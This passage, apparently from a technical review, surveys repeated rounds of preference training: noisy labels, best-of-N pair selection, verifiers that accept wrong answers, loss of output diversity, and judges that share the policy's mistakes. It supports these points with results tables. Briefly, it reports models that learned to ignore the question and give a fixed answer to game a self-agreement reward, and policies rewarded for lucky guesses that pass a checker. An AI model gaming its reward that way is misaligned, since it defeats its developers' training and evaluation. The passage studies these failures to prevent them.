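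Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested how wrong labels affect such updates. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts for three rounds, with the latest policy as the reference. In each new round, the policy generated candidate responses, the reward model UltraRM-13B scored them to form pairs, and Fu and Xue randomly reversed a fixed share of the labels.

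The alternative reference model is a weighted average of the parameters of all policies so far, with weights learned from the preference data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's responses to those of the original model.

| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
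| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With clean labels, the win rate rose in every round, so updating the reference did not cause a decline alone. With 10% of the labels reversed, the win rate fell in the third round, losing part of its earlier gain. It fell more sharply on prompts from a different dataset, from 57.4% to 51.1%. The averaged reference prevented the decline when 10% or 30% of the labels were reversed, but helped little when half or more were.

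The study did not test the original model as a fixed reference, so the averaged reference may be no better than this simpler option. The decline it reports also differs from ordinary over-optimisation of a reward model, because UltraRM both labelled the pairs and provided the "gold" score. With 10% of the labels reversed, that score fell from 0.621 to 0.589 between the second and third rounds. Exploiting UltraRM's errors would have raised the score, so the reversed labels or the training itself must have caused the fall.

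Updating the reference model gradually is another compromise. In their J-BOND experiments on Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues compared a reference that slowly follows the policy with one that jumps to the latest policy every 50 steps. Reward rose equally fast with both, but the slowly moving reference kept the policy much closer to the original model.

### Best-of-N pairs over four rounds

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on N. The study trained three models on maths problems with four rounds of DPO. A program checked the final answers, and each pair combined a response that passed with a random one that failed. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests after the last round.

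| Model | Before training | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |

More samples brought little or no benefit. For the Llama model with N = 16, accuracy peaked at 21.5% after the first round and fell to 20.7% by the fourth. Repeated runs varied by several tenths of a point, so this is weak evidence of a decline.

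A larger N produced more pairs because it yielded correct solutions to problems that the policy rarely solves. The Llama model had about 5,200 pairs with N = 2 and 16,200 with N = 16. When Rao and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs for each of the four values of N, accuracy was always between 21.3% and 21.4%. The small disadvantage of a large N therefore seems to come from the additional pairs.

Rao and colleagues argue that many of those pairs reward lucky guesses. Let p be the probability that a solution is correct and ε the probability that an incorrect one passes the check. The share of passing solutions that are incorrect is

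(1 − p) · ε / [ p + (1 − p) · ε ]

If a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong on problems that the policy solves half the time, but 49% are wrong on problems it solves 5% of the time. The overall share of wrong answers among those accepted may grow over repeated rounds. As the policy improves, it stops giving wrong answers to easy problems, so these drop out of the data and hard problems supply a larger share of the preference pairs.

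The alternative, PACE, starts with only two samples. If both fail, the program gives the policy one of the failed solutions and the known answer, and the policy writes a corrected solution. The program keeps the correction only if the policy reaches the right answer again from the corrected reasoning alone. The corrected and failed solutions then form a preference pair. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 19.8% after the first round to 22.2% after the fourth, only half a point above ordinary DPO with N = 2.

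Another test complicates the argument for small N. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the known answers with "0", so the program rewarded a wrong answer on those problems. The table shows the Llama model's accuracy after each round.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, N = 2 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| DPO, N = 16 | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
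| PACE | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

The policy produced a response matching the false answer on 28.1% of the corrupted problems with N = 16 and 4.3% with N = 2, but accuracy fell much further with N = 2. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of useful pairs, but the corruption had removed only about 12% of them. PACE lost slightly more of its pairs and kept improving. The cause of the collapse is therefore unclear, but a small N is evidently not enough to make repeated rounds safe.

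### Loss of diversity

Repeated selection also makes a policy's responses more alike. If a response's score is unrelated to its probability under the original policy, exact compounding divides the effective number of different responses by e^KL. Three rounds with N = 8 reduce it by a factor of about 190. The next round selects from less varied samples, and the gap between the best and worst narrows.

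Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, found that as models were trained repeatedly on problem-solving tasks, their accuracy with one attempt per problem improved, but the variety of their outputs and their performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems declined. A developer who tracks only that accuracy would miss both declines.

Individual responses can also become more repetitive over successive rounds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes up to six rounds of DPO on a model that puts another model's internal activity into words. The early rounds brought large gains and the later ones smaller gains, while the descriptions became more repetitive. The descriptions remained specific to their inputs, so the model had not collapsed into giving the same answer for every input. The developers chose the version with the best validation results instead of defaulting to the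 last one.

Mixing in original data limits drift in Ferbach and colleagues' theory, but it may not fully preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) calls this a partial remedy and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards from round to round. For preference data, this could mean using a reward model that favours brief answers in one round and one that favours detail in the next. The argument is theoretical and concerns generative models in general, so its value for best-of-N pairs is untested.

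### Judges that share the policy's mistakes

Repeated rounds of training can tolerate some bad labels if the errors are not all biased in the same direction. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines repeated training when an adversary corrupts some of the selections. In some cases, average reward still converges to its maximum, but the process becomes vulnerable when the corrupted selections conflict with users' preferences.

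A judge that shares the policy's mistakes makes errors of this kind consistently. In the Moon example, suppose the policy and the judge both wrongly attribute the phases to the Earth's shadow. The policy would often write response C, and the judge would choose it. The next policy would write C more often, and sampling again would not expose the error.

In the extreme case, a policy supplies its own labels. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models trained for a long time on answers that their own samples agreed on. The models learned to ignore the question and give a fixed answer, which guarantees agreement. The earlier work attributed this collapse to imperfect feedback that reinforced itself.

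Separate judges can also miss many errors. Rao and colleagues had human experts and two language models re-examine solutions that had passed the automatic check. They grouped the problems by how many samples the policy needed to produce both a passing and a failing solution. The table shows the share of passing solutions each evaluator considered wrong.

| Evaluator | 2 samples | 3–4 samples | 5–8 samples |
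|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| 32-billion-parameter reasoning model | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

On the hardest problems, the reasoning model flagged half as many solutions as the experts did, and Qwen2.5-72B flagged about a quarter as many. Using either model to filter the pairs would leave many false solutions in the data. People would need to check a sample of pairs each round to find out how many remain.
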